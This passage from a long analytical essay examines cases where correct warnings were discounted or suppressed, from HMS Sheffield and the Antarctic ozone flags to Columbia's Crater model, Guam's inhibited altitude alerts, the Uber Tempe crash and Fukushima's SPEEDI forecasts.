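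*Invincible* had also made its own detection. By the time *Glasgow* reported, the fleet had two different signs of the attack from two ships, but officers had already dismissed the first. *Our War*, a history on the HMS Coventry D118 website, says that *Coventry*, another destroyer, also detected the attack and fired chaff. It gives no times, so that detection may have come too late to help. The signs were not wholly independent, because the same atmospheric conditions could produce both false tracks and false radar signals. But an officer who dismisses each uncertain report as it arrives cannot use one to corroborate another.

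The best check anyone made of the alarm is in Batho's account. When he reached the operations room, he asked whether any British fighters were patrolling in the direction of the reported radar. He was told no, which ruled out the usual cause of the earlier false alarms. He still did not fire chaff. The ship carried 48 rockets and each defensive pattern used 16, so three false alarms would have used them all. He had also received intelligence reports that Argentina had not managed to fit Exocets to its jets, and he expected an attack with ordinary bombs.

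The scarcity of chaff partly justifies saving it, but calling the crew to action stations would only have deprived them of rest. *Glasgow*'s crew had been through the same days of false reports, yet they fired chaff and went to action stations. This suggests that the false alarms alone did not decide the outcome, although *Glasgow*'s crew were looking at their own instruments while *Sheffield*'s had only another ship's report.

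Batho was also away from the operations room when the warning came, which he later called a serious error of judgement. In Hansard (1986), a defence minister attributed the doubt about *Glasgow*'s warning to the spurious contacts of earlier days and the ships' inexperience of Exocet attacks from the air. He added that *Sheffield*'s crew understood the threat too late to respond. An alert crew might have fired chaff in time. The blog's author thinks this would probably have worked, but Batho was not certain that the result would have been different.

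In Hansard (1983), a minister denied the well-known explanation that HMS Sheffield's computers had identified the Exocet as friendly, and said that they had worked properly. The public record is still incomplete. MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006) reported the release of the naval inquiry's findings, but the published version had parts removed, and sources still differ about the ship's last minutes. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* page lists a 55-page file, including the inquiry report, that the government declassified in 2017.

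### A terrain warning with no false history

The captain of the Superjet at Mount Salak reacted as if his terrain warning system had often been wrong, but investigators recorded no earlier false warnings on that aircraft, so his suspicion of the database must have had another source.

One possible source is the equipment manual, which the National Transportation Safety Committee quotes. It allowed pilots to switch off the forward-looking warnings if they had concerns about the warnings' reliability, and advised them to do so at airports known to produce false alerts. It also required immediate action on a red warning. A pilot who had read the manual would know that databases contain errors, but also that he must act on a red warning before finding out whether an error had caused it.

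Another possible source is his work on the system's certification, which included nine test flights totalling nearly 24 hours. Testing a terrain warning means setting it off on purpose when the crew already know about the terrain. Someone who has heard many such warnings may come to treat them as information about the equipment rather than the ground. That habit suited test flights, but he may have kept it when flying in cloud around an unfamiliar mountain range. The committee did not draw this connection, and three recorded words are too little evidence to establish it.

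The database was correct. Test pilots loaded the same map of Indonesia into a simulator, replayed the flight and got accurate warnings. The captain could not run that test in the air, but he could have climbed first and questioned the database later. He could also have compared his altitude with the published minimums, which did not depend on the warning system's map. They were 6,900 feet within 25 nautical miles of the airport's radio beacon on that side and 13,200 feet beyond it. The aircraft was about 28 miles out at roughly 6,000 feet.

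When a forward-looking warning sounds, both pilots' navigation displays change automatically to show the terrain. Pressing the buttons that silence the warning clears the dangerous terrain from both displays. Switching off the warnings therefore also removed the picture that could have changed the captain's mind.

Someone had turned off the warning sound on the Jakarta radar system, so alerts only blinked on the screen. The committee gives no reason. A visual alert appeared when the aircraft circled over a military training area, but not as it approached the mountain.

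### Target and 3CX

Security software produces far more alarms than most pilots or sailors ever face. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the theft in March 2014, relying heavily on press reports. Target had installed intrusion-detection software from FireEye, which flagged the attackers' programs on 30 November, before any card data had left Target's network, and again on 2 December. Security staff in Bangalore passed the alerts to Target's operations centre in Minneapolis, where nobody stopped the attack. Target learned of the theft after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

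There is little evidence that Target was a pure case of the cry-wolf effect, though popular accounts often present it as one. The company said that its systems logged a vast number of events every week, and that its team had looked at the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". This could mean that the team thought the alerts were false, or that it thought they were real but minor. There is also no public figure for how many of FireEye's earlier alerts at Target had been false, so it is impossible to say whether the team trusted the alerts as much as their record justified. FireEye's product could delete malware automatically, but Target had reportedly turned this feature off, which left the decision to people.

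The disbelief is easier to see at 3CX, which makes business phone software. In March 2023 attackers hid malicious code in an update to its desktop program. From 22 March, security products began to flag the program on customers' computers, and customers asked about it on the company's forum. Some assumed the alerts were false and set their security software to allow the program. 3CX staff suggested that customers contact the makers of the security software. On 29 March the security firm CrowdStrike publicly reported an attack, and the next day 3CX confirmed it and told customers to uninstall the program.

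The customers had reasons to disbelieve the alarms. Security products sometimes flag harmless programs, particularly just after an update, when the new files are unfamiliar. The flagged program also carried 3CX's valid digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows which company issued a file. But attackers who have got inside a company can have their own code signed too, so customers could not use the signature to tell a false alarm from a real attack.

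The customers' experience of false alarms came mostly from other programs and other updates. That experience was a reasonable basis for judging one alert on one computer. Once several customers reported the same behaviour, they needed to know whether the program was doing anything it had no reason to do, such as contacting unfamiliar servers. 3CX was the natural company to ask, but it might itself have been compromised, so its trust in its own product was not independent evidence that the program was safe. The incident-response firm Mandiant later traced the break-in to a 3CX employee who had installed a compromised trading program from another company.

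### Bug reports written by AI

Since about 2024, maintainers of free software have had to deal with a new kind of false alarm. Anyone can ask a language model to find a security flaw in a program and submit the answer, which is usually fluent, detailed and plausible even when the flaw does not exist. An expert has to check each report, even though it took almost no effort to write.

The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Most of the rest were therefore reports he did not classify as slop, though he could not always tell how a report had been written.

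About two reports arrived each week. Three or four members of a seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At a 5% success rate, the team had to examine 20 reports to find one real flaw, which took between 30 and 240 person-hours. When Stenberg announced in January 2026 that the rewards would end, he said that more than 15% of reports had been genuine in earlier years. That share had fallen by at least two thirds, which justified more scepticism about the average report.

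Not every report involving AI deserved scepticism. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of possible faults that he had found with AI code-analysis tools. Stenberg praised the list, and the project used it to fix dozens of bugs, most of them minor. Rogers used tools built to analyse code and could judge their output, while many of the people who submitted slop seem to have passed on a chatbot's answer without understanding it. The curl team avoided wrongly dismissing his list because it read what he had sent. A team that rejected every report involving AI on sight would have dismissed the list because of bad reports from a very different source.

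The distrust of these reports also became outdated quickly. By April 2026, Stenberg was describing a flood of security reports that included much less slop and many very good submissions. They still took hours of his day, now because so many deserved an answer.

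## Correct readings blocked by rules in the software

Software designers can decide in advance which outputs to doubt and write that decision into the program, whereas the curl maintainers read the reports they doubted before rejecting them. Designers usually set plausibility limits, and the software treats any reading outside them as probably wrong. UNIVAC's program used such a limit to reject any count with an unusual number of votes per precinct. Similarly, the computer at Three Mile Island printed question marks in place of temperatures above 700°F.

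Such limits are usually sensible. If a weather station that has never recorded more than 45°C suddenly reports 400°C, a broken wire is a far more likely cause than a heatwave. The limit is in effect a prior probability that the programmer chose. Operators can revise their own priors when conditions change, but somebody has to edit the code to change the limit.

The consequences depend on what the software does with an implausible reading. It can discard the reading, keep it but flag it as doubtful, or wait for more evidence before acting on it. The best-known story about a plausibility limit is about the Antarctic ozone hole, and people who tell it usually confuse discarding with flagging.

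### The Antarctic ozone readings

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, and a typical amount is 300 units, which would form a layer 3 millimetres thick if brought down to the ground. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. The American satellite Nimbus-7 had been mapping ozone since late 1978, but NASA had not announced any such fall.

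Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, rejected as a myth the popular story that NASA's computer threw the low readings away and that nobody there knew about them until the British paper came out. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had asked NASA about the story after repeatedly hearing a version that blamed modern statistical methods, and he printed McPeters's answer in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters traced the story to a wrong answer given on the television programme *NOVA* by a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the ozone data. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from Lawrence Hall of Science, still tells the popular version.

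The software flagged low readings and kept them. The satellite's mapping instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission faults were bound to spoil some of them. One check therefore flagged any reading below 180 units. McPeters thought this reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. There had been unreliable ones, such as the readings of 110 to 120 units from an Antarctic station in 1958 that NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, mentions. Instruments elsewhere on the continent did not confirm those readings.

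The limit also reflected how the instrument worked. It measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. To convert this into an ozone total, the software needed a starting assumption about how ozone varied with height, which it took from 21 standard profiles. According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process a reading far outside that range, so a true value of 150 was hard to measure as well as unexpected.

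NASA's *Annual Records* now gives lowest values of 194 units for 1979 and 170 for 1982. These figures cast doubt on the claim that nobody had seen a value below 200 units before 1983, which the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt repeats in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). NASA has reprocessed the data since 1984, so the team may have had different figures then. If the figures were close, a few readings had probably crossed the limit a year before the surge that the team noticed, and a few flags would have been easy to miss among the ordinary errors.

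### The check that was wrong

The team was about nine months behind, so it processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984. (Bhartia and McPeters say June, McPeters's earlier letter says July and Schmidt says August.) Quality control then showed a sudden increase in flags for low ozone. The team first suspected the instrument, which was five years old and on a satellite designed to last one year, but soon ruled out an instrument fault.

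The next step was to compare the satellite's readings with those from an instrument on the ground. The only Antarctic readings available for that October came from the American station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The ground instrument estimated ozone by comparing the strength of sunlight at different wavelengths, and the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Scientists responsible for the South Pole data did not report the error in print until 1986.

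NASA's team checked the satellite against an independent source, the South Pole station, whose normal readings were wrong. The station had a good record, so the team had a sound reason to doubt the satellite. British readings from Halley Bay would have supported the satellite, but the British did not send them to the international archive that NASA was using.

Shanklin had written to NASA on 10 October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of about 200 units. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that launched balloons and rockets, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there contacted the satellite team. That team could not have answered him then, because it had not yet processed the month's data. In a comment under Gavin Schmidt's article, Shanklin recalled that he had separately asked about the satellite readings and that "fortunately" nobody had replied.

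In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new ozone readings directly to NASA, and they agreed with the satellite data. That December the NASA team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague, reporting "anomalously small ozone densities" in October of both 1983 and 1984. The British paper appeared before the conference, which was held in August 1985. In Prague the NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia presented a map showing that the ozone loss extended across Antarctica, which a single ground station could not have shown.

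### What Farman and Chubachi remembered

Farman gave a less flattering account in an interview for the British Library, which a reader quoted under Schmidt's article. He said that NASA's software had flagged about 70% of the October data but that "no-one was looking at it". He also said that NASA found out around January 1985 and did not finish reworking the data until that October. He acknowledged that NASA had not deleted the readings.

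The December abstract is strong evidence against the January date. It shows that the team knew about the low readings months before the British paper came out, but not that anyone noticed the flags in mid-1984. The evidence for that comes from team members, who had a reputation to defend. The account Bhartia gave to Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, is much the same as the one McPeters gave in 1990, but the two were colleagues and could easily have influenced each other's memories. Their version is still better supported than Farman's, because Farman did not directly see how NASA handled its flags.

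The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had met the same problem two years earlier. Chubachi (1990), in *南極オゾンホールとの出会い* ("Encounter with the Antarctic ozone hole"), describes a reading of 230 units at Japan's Syowa station on 4 September 1982, after readings of around 300 in late August. He and a colleague inspected the instrument and found nothing wrong. Readings fell to about 210 in October, then jumped back to normal at the end of the month. When he returned to Japan, he found that his figures agreed well with the South Pole station's figures for 1982, which were correct, unlike the 1983 figures that misled NASA.

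Chubachi presented the result at an ozone conference in Greece in September 1984. His was the only presentation on Antarctic ozone, and it drew little response. His written report, *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station* (Chubachi, 1984), came out in the month when NASA submitted its abstract. Its summary focuses on a rise from 240 to 380 units within 34 hours in late October and does not mention a decline from earlier years, so readers would have needed to know already that 240 was unusually low.

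The NASA team's doubts about the readings delayed a correct finding by some months, which makes this a mild case of suppression. The harm was probably small. Schmidt thinks that if Farman had not reported the ozone loss, one of the other groups soon would have, with a similar effect on the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals.

### Counting the rejected readings

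The team noticed the flags because there were suddenly so many. In an invented example, random faults push one reading in 1,000 below a limit, so the software flags about 100 of the 100,000 readings in a month. If the faults are independent, chance will rarely move that number by more than 30 either way. If the software flags 5,000 readings one month, random faults cannot explain the increase, so something has changed that affects many readings at once.

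A limit that tests each reading separately treats the five-thousandth low reading the same as the first, although by then the assumption behind the limit is in serious doubt. To detect the problem, a person or a program has to compare the number of flagged readings with the usual number.

All 5,000 readings come from one instrument, so either a single fault or a real change in the world could have produced them. A surge in rejected readings is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor reason to accept them all as correct.

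The pattern of the flags counted against a general fault in the instrument. A deteriorating instrument would probably have given strange readings over other parts of the world too, but those outside the Antarctic region looked normal. The instrument could still have had a fault that appeared only near the poles, where the sun is low and the measurement is more sensitive to noise, so the team had good reason to want a reading from the ground.

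### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997 Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam at night in rain. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle, was out of service. The captain descended below the minimum heights on the approach chart, and the aircraft hit Nimitz Hill about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people aboard, 228 died.

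The radar software at Guam, like Jakarta's, was supposed to alert the controller when an aircraft was too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for the software and had turned it off within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it had produced many nuisance alarms. It could still give alerts only in a ring one mile wide at the edge of its range, entirely over the sea and covering less than 4% of the original area. FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a summary of the accident, attributes this decision to concerns about reliability.

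The NTSB simulated the system without the inhibition. According to NTSB's *KAL Flight 801*, the notes to an animation of the flight, the alert would have begun at 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. The investigators judged this long enough for the radar controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew and the crew to avoid the hill, according to their findings, reproduced in FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022). They blamed the crash mainly on the crew and listed the captain's fatigue, poor training and the inhibition as contributing factors.

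Each of those steps could have failed. The radar controller did not monitor the flight after handing it over to the tower, though an audible alarm might have regained his attention. It is less certain that the captain would have responded. He did not react properly to the callouts from the cockpit's own ground proximity system as the aircraft descended, or to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. He might also have doubted a message from the tower, though it would have reached him earlier and from outside the cockpit.

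The same captain may also have relied too much on a wrong instrument reading shortly before he failed to act on correct ones. He became confused about whether the glideslope was working, although the crew had enough information to know that it was unusable. A radio receiver can pick up stray signals and show a glideslope where none exists.

The nuisance alarms were a problem, but the FAA's solution removed every correct warning near the airport along with the false ones. A stricter alarm threshold might have kept some of the correct warnings.

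Inhibiting the system also meant that a lack of alerts was no longer evidence that no aircraft was too low, and a controller who did not know about the change could not have distinguished this from a working system with no alerts to give. The investigators criticised the FAA's quality assurance for the system as inadequate, and the NTSB repeated in its later letter of recommendations that the agency had failed to manage the system properly.

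Flight 801 is not quite a typical override, because no one on duty that night had a warning to reject. The radar was tracking the aircraft, but the software did not use the aircraft's height to produce an alert. People had decided well before takeoff that such alerts were not worth having.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

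Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept excluding the evidence of this from its calculation. Uber's designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. That was an assumption about what was plausible, although it was not written as a numerical limit. The software did not detect that a collision was coming until 1.2 seconds before impact.

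The car's software then waited one second before responding to the emergency it had detected. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, which is dangerous in traffic. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard, or the human operator in the driver's seat could take over. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the car gave no warning during the delay. It sounded an alert only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

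By a rough calculation, a car doing a little over 40 mph that starts braking hard 1.2 seconds before a collision will hit at around half its original speed, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. Removing the one-second delay might not have slowed the car this much, because Uber had also programmed it to brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever the test software was driving.

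The software detected an object 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it. The delay then used up one second of the remaining time. People sometimes say the car saw a pedestrian almost six seconds ahead and ignored her, but for the first 4.4 seconds there was no correct warning to suppress. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

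The repeated changes of classification were informative in the same way as the surge of ozone flags. Although any one label could have been a mistake, a run of conflicting labels for something that stayed in view suggested that a real object was there and the software could not identify it. That would have been a reason to slow down before knowing what the object was.

### What people can still recover

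The three kinds of rule differ mainly in whether anyone can correct a mistake, and how soon.

| What the rule does | What remains of a correct reading | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discards it | Nothing, unless the original data survive elsewhere | Nobody knows that anything is missing |
| Flags it | The reading, marked as doubtful | Nobody looks at the flags, or somebody looks too late |
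| Delays the response | The reading, with less time to act on it | The event happens before the wait is over |

Discarded readings can sometimes be recovered. The technicians at Three Mile Island could still measure the missing temperatures at the wires. Software can also record how many readings it discards, which takes almost no storage and would at least reveal a surge. The system at Guam had no such record for the area where alerts were inhibited, so the FAA could not use it to learn how often aircraft were flying too low near the airport.

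Flagging a reading keeps the data but can delay its use. NASA could return to the October 1983 readings, add profiles for very low ozone and produce a usable map, because the readings were still in the files and the ozone layer was changing over years. The same flag on an aircraft's altitude would have been useless to the people aboard unless someone saw it within about a minute.

The right length for a delay depends on how long false alarms usually last and how quickly the real event develops. A one-second pause would make no practical difference to an alarm on an overheating pump bearing, and it would remove any false alarm caused by a momentary electrical fault. In Tempe, one second was nearly all the time available. The designers could reasonably have expected an emergency to leave more time, but that depended on the rest of the software recognising the danger early.

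## Forecasts that specialists had but decision-makers discounted or never saw

The low-altitude alerts at Guam never left the software. In other cases, specialists receive a machine's output, but the people who have to act on it never hear of it or hear a milder version. For example, officials in Philadelphia withheld UNIVAC's first forecast from CBS. Specialists normally interpret raw results before passing them on, so it is hard to tell at the time whether they are interpreting a result or suppressing it.

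### Columbia and the Crater program

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot air entered the wing through the damage and melted its structure. The shuttle broke up, and all seven crew members died (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003).

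NASA staff noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Over the following weekend, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated it with a program called Crater. Heat-resistant tiles covered the shuttle's underside, and Crater calculated how deep a piece of debris would penetrate a tile:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

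L is the length of the debris, d its diameter and ρ_P its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. If L and d both increase tenfold, L/d stays the same and the predicted depth also increases tenfold.

The equation began in 1966 as a way to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids. Engineers later adapted it to tiles and calibrated it by firing small projectiles at them. They normally used it on launch day to judge whether ice on the fuel tank was a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the tested range with the foam that hit *Columbia*:

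| Property of the debris | Tested or valid range | *Columbia*'s foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Thickness | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by thickness | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the tested range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The analysts' upper estimate at the time was 640 times. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed that such debris could hit the shuttle.

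Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. Such a hole would have exposed the aluminium underneath to re-entry heat, which could have burned through it.

### Why the analysts discounted the result

In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made. Engineers therefore called it "conservative" and assumed it was overestimating the damage again. The equation also left out the bottom layer of each tile, which was denser and much stronger than the rest. The analysts judged that this layer would have stopped the foam.

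Crater did exaggerate the damage in tests, but those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The board concluded that Crater's precision outside that range was unknown, so it could have erred in either direction. The tile's strong bottom layer, which the equation ignored, was a better reason to doubt the prediction, but the team had neither a test nor a theory to show that the layer would stop a piece this large.

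The foam's size was a good reason to distrust Crater's prediction of serious damage, but it did not justify predicting minor damage. The analyst at Enbridge made a similar mistake when he called a leak alarm false because the software was unreliable. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this strike. He did not consult the more experienced team in California, which had handled such work until that month.

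### The wrong place

The fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, where the foam broke through panel 8, made of a hard, heat-resistant material called reinforced carbon-carbon. Crater's prediction was right that the foam had put the shuttle in danger, but it placed the damage in the tiles. Nobody knows whether the foam would have gone through a tile if it had hit one.

The analysts came closer with a similar equation for the carbon panels, calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Another team traced the foam's likely paths, and in one scenario the foam hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Together, the two results pointed to a hole in the front edge.

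The analysts discounted this as well. Foam is less dense than ice, so they reasoned that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels. Twelve scenarios had the foam hitting tiles, which helps explain why the team concentrated on the tiles. People at NASA had also long believed that foam could not harm the panels. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a real panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

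### What the managers heard

The engineers had already discounted both predictions themselves, although popular accounts say managers ignored engineers who knew the shuttle was in danger. The engineers presented their work at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater was far outside its tested range. They also concluded that their limited analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

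One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". It gave the size of the foam relative to the test pieces only at the bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

An hour after the 40-minute briefing began, McCormack gave the mission's managers a spoken summary of about three minutes. He mentioned Crater, possible "significant tile damage" and "a lot of uncertainty", but said the heat analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He did not say that Crater had predicted a hole through the tile, or that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in its tests. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether this meant there was no catastrophic damage and only tiles to replace after landing. McCormack agreed that the damage would only require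 repairs between flights. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

The managers were inclined to accept this answer. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one flight in ten, and all of those flights had landed safely. This was good evidence that foam strikes were usually harmless, but weaker evidence about this one, which was larger than any seen before. Ham doubted the argument NASA had used to keep flying after a similar loss of foam in October. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to her superior on 21 January. By then she was mainly worried about what this meant for the next launch.

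### The pictures nobody took

Military satellites or telescopes might have been able to photograph the wing, which would have let the engineers check for damage without relying on Crater. Engineers and their managers made three requests for pictures, but Ham stopped the effort on 22 January after failing to find anyone with a formal "requirement" for them. The team was told that the need had to be "mandatory". To show that, it had to prove that the damage was dangerous, which it could not do without the pictures.

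Ham also reportedly said that there was no point in looking because nothing could be done about any damage. That would have been a good reason not to look, but nobody had checked whether it was true. When the board later asked NASA to investigate, NASA judged a repair in orbit to be high risk, but found that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* was "challenging but feasible". *Atlantis* could have been ready by 10 February, and *Columbia*'s crew could have stayed alive until 15 February.

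This plan needed a nearly flawless launch and would have exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. It also required NASA to know about the damage by about 22 January. Crater's result was available on the weekend of the 18th and 19th, but the managers did not hear a summary until the 24th. Even a perfectly accurate summary would probably have come too late by then, unless someone had already asked for pictures. Crater's result was useful for deciding whether to request pictures even though it put the damage in the wrong place, because a photograph of the wing could have shown damage to the tiles or to the front edge.

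### Fukushima and SPEEDI

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. The government had a computer system for such an accident, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, or SPEEDI. It used weather forecasts, a terrain map and data on the radioactive material escaping from a plant to calculate where the material would go and how much radiation people there would receive.

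The data on the release never arrived. A device that passed on the plant's readings lost power because its backup battery was not connected. Workers had found four months earlier that the battery's cable was too short, but had not come back to replace it. The battery would have lasted only about two hours anyway, and the government's data line failed the same afternoon.

SPEEDI's operators therefore ran it every hour with an assumed release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny standard amount. Because the wind carries a large release the same way as a small one, these runs could predict the plume's direction and where it would be relatively concentrated, but not anyone's dose.

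Meanwhile the government was issuing its evacuation orders as circles around the plant. The official inquiry's final report compared them with SPEEDI's hourly runs in its chapter *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*:

| Order | Time issued | Direction of spread in SPEEDI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate within 3 km | 9:23 p.m., 11 March | Out to sea |
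| Evacuate within 10 km | 5:44 a.m., 12 March | Out to sea until midday, then south, west and north |
| Evacuate within 20 km | 6:25 p.m., 12 March | North at first, then mostly out to sea |
| Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | 11:00 a.m., 15 March | South-west, then west to north-west until the early hours of 16 March |

On 15 March the wind carried radioactive material inland. That day Minamisoma helped residents who wanted to leave, and many went to Iitate and Kawamata, north-west of the plant. The mayor of Namie decided that morning to move the town's residents inland to Nihonmatsu. The inquiry found that people from Minamisoma and Namie who set out at about 3 p.m. or later probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

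The radiation doses that researchers could later estimate were mostly low, though nobody could have known on 15 March that they would be. The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, reported estimates for about 14,000 residents of three badly affected towns and villages. Over the first four months, 0.7% of them received 10 millisieverts or more, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan, not counting exposure from anything they breathed in or swallowed. Officials checked children's thyroid glands in three municipalities in late March and found none above the screening level.

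### Why the forecasts stayed inside the government

Several agencies received the hourly runs. None used them to plan the evacuation or considered publishing them, because officials thought that runs based on an assumed release did not show real radiation levels. They were right about the levels, but the predicted direction could still be correct.

On 15 March, reporters asked the science ministry about SPEEDI, for which it was responsible. The ministry's leaders then looked at a run that assumed all the radioactive material in the reactors had escaped at once. The run showed dangerous clouds over north-eastern Japan. The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) describes an internal document, dated 19 March, recording that ministers and senior officials had decided on the 15th to withhold the forecasts. According to the document, the forecasts "could by no means be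 released to the public".

The government's inquiry found instead that the meeting had reached no concrete decision about publication. Its interim report had quoted a participant as warning of "unnecessary confusion", but the inquiry dropped the remark from its final report after others at the meeting denied it. Documents written soon after a meeting are usually better evidence than later interviews, but this one, written four days afterward, may have presented a vague discussion as a decision. Iwasaki (2013), a meteorologist, attributes the government's silence to both a fear of panic and the uncertainty of the forecasts.

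There was reason to be careful with the worst-case run, because it described something that had not happened. That reason did not apply to the hourly runs, which only indicated which way the plume would go.

Responsibility for SPEEDI then became unclear. At a meeting on 16 March, the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, gave the Nuclear Safety Commission the job of evaluating radiation measurements. Nobody there mentioned SPEEDI. The ministry nevertheless decided that the commission should run the system and publish its results, and sent over two operators. The commission accepted the operators but did not think it had taken over SPEEDI. On 23 March the commission published a first result, an estimate worked backwards from radiation measurements. Edano ordered the release of all the results on 25 April.

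Prime Minister Naoto Kan first received fallout estimates 11 days after the explosion of 12 March, according to UPI's *Report criticizes Fukushima evacuations* (2011). In a July 2012 report, the science ministry acknowledged that it should have considered briefing other parts of the government in the first days, according to *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*.

### Could SPEEDI have guided the evacuation?

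The government's inquiry considered SPEEDI's hourly runs useful for deciding which way people should go, but NAIIC concluded that without data on the release, the results were not accurate or reliable enough to set evacuation zones. NAIIC added that the public had misunderstood the estimate published on 23 March, believing that the government had possessed it during the accident and ignored it.

In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared SPEEDI's forecasts with readings from monitoring posts within 30 km of the plant. On the afternoon of 12 March and on 15 and 16 March, SPEEDI predicted the plume's movements broadly correctly but was often two or three hours late. It did badly on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the air was nearly calm and small amounts of material drifted in various directions. Chino worked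 for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor had developed SPEEDI, but anyone can check his comparison because the forecasts and readings are public.

An error of two or three hours would make SPEEDI a poor guide to whether a convoy should leave at three o'clock or five. The hourly runs also looked only about two hours ahead at first. But officials had longer forecasts for 15 March. At 2:32 that morning, the government's local emergency centre received a map showing higher radiation to the south until late morning and to the north-west in the evening. At 6:51, eight hours before the 3 p.m. departure, the nuclear regulator's emergency centre received another map, which correctly showed ground contamination to the north-west.

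To use the forecast, officials also needed evidence that the plant was releasing radioactive material. They had strong evidence by 9 a.m., when the radiation near its main gate was 11,930 microsieverts an hour. SPEEDI showed where the plume was likely to go. Neither the reading nor the forecast gave the dose in Iitate, but together they were a good reason to tell people not to travel north-west that afternoon.

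The science ministry did trust the SPEEDI forecast for one purpose, directing its radiation monitoring. According to the ministry's report, cited by Chino, the forecast let the ministry send a monitoring team promptly to the north-west. That evening its monitoring car measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie.

The two inquiries seem to have answered different questions. NAIIC was right that a forecast with no dose could not show where an evacuation zone should end. But the circular zones were not based on measured doses either, and Iwasaki argues that dispersion forecasts would have been a much better guide. For people already evacuating, the government inquiry's view is more persuasive, because the forecast gave the direction they needed.

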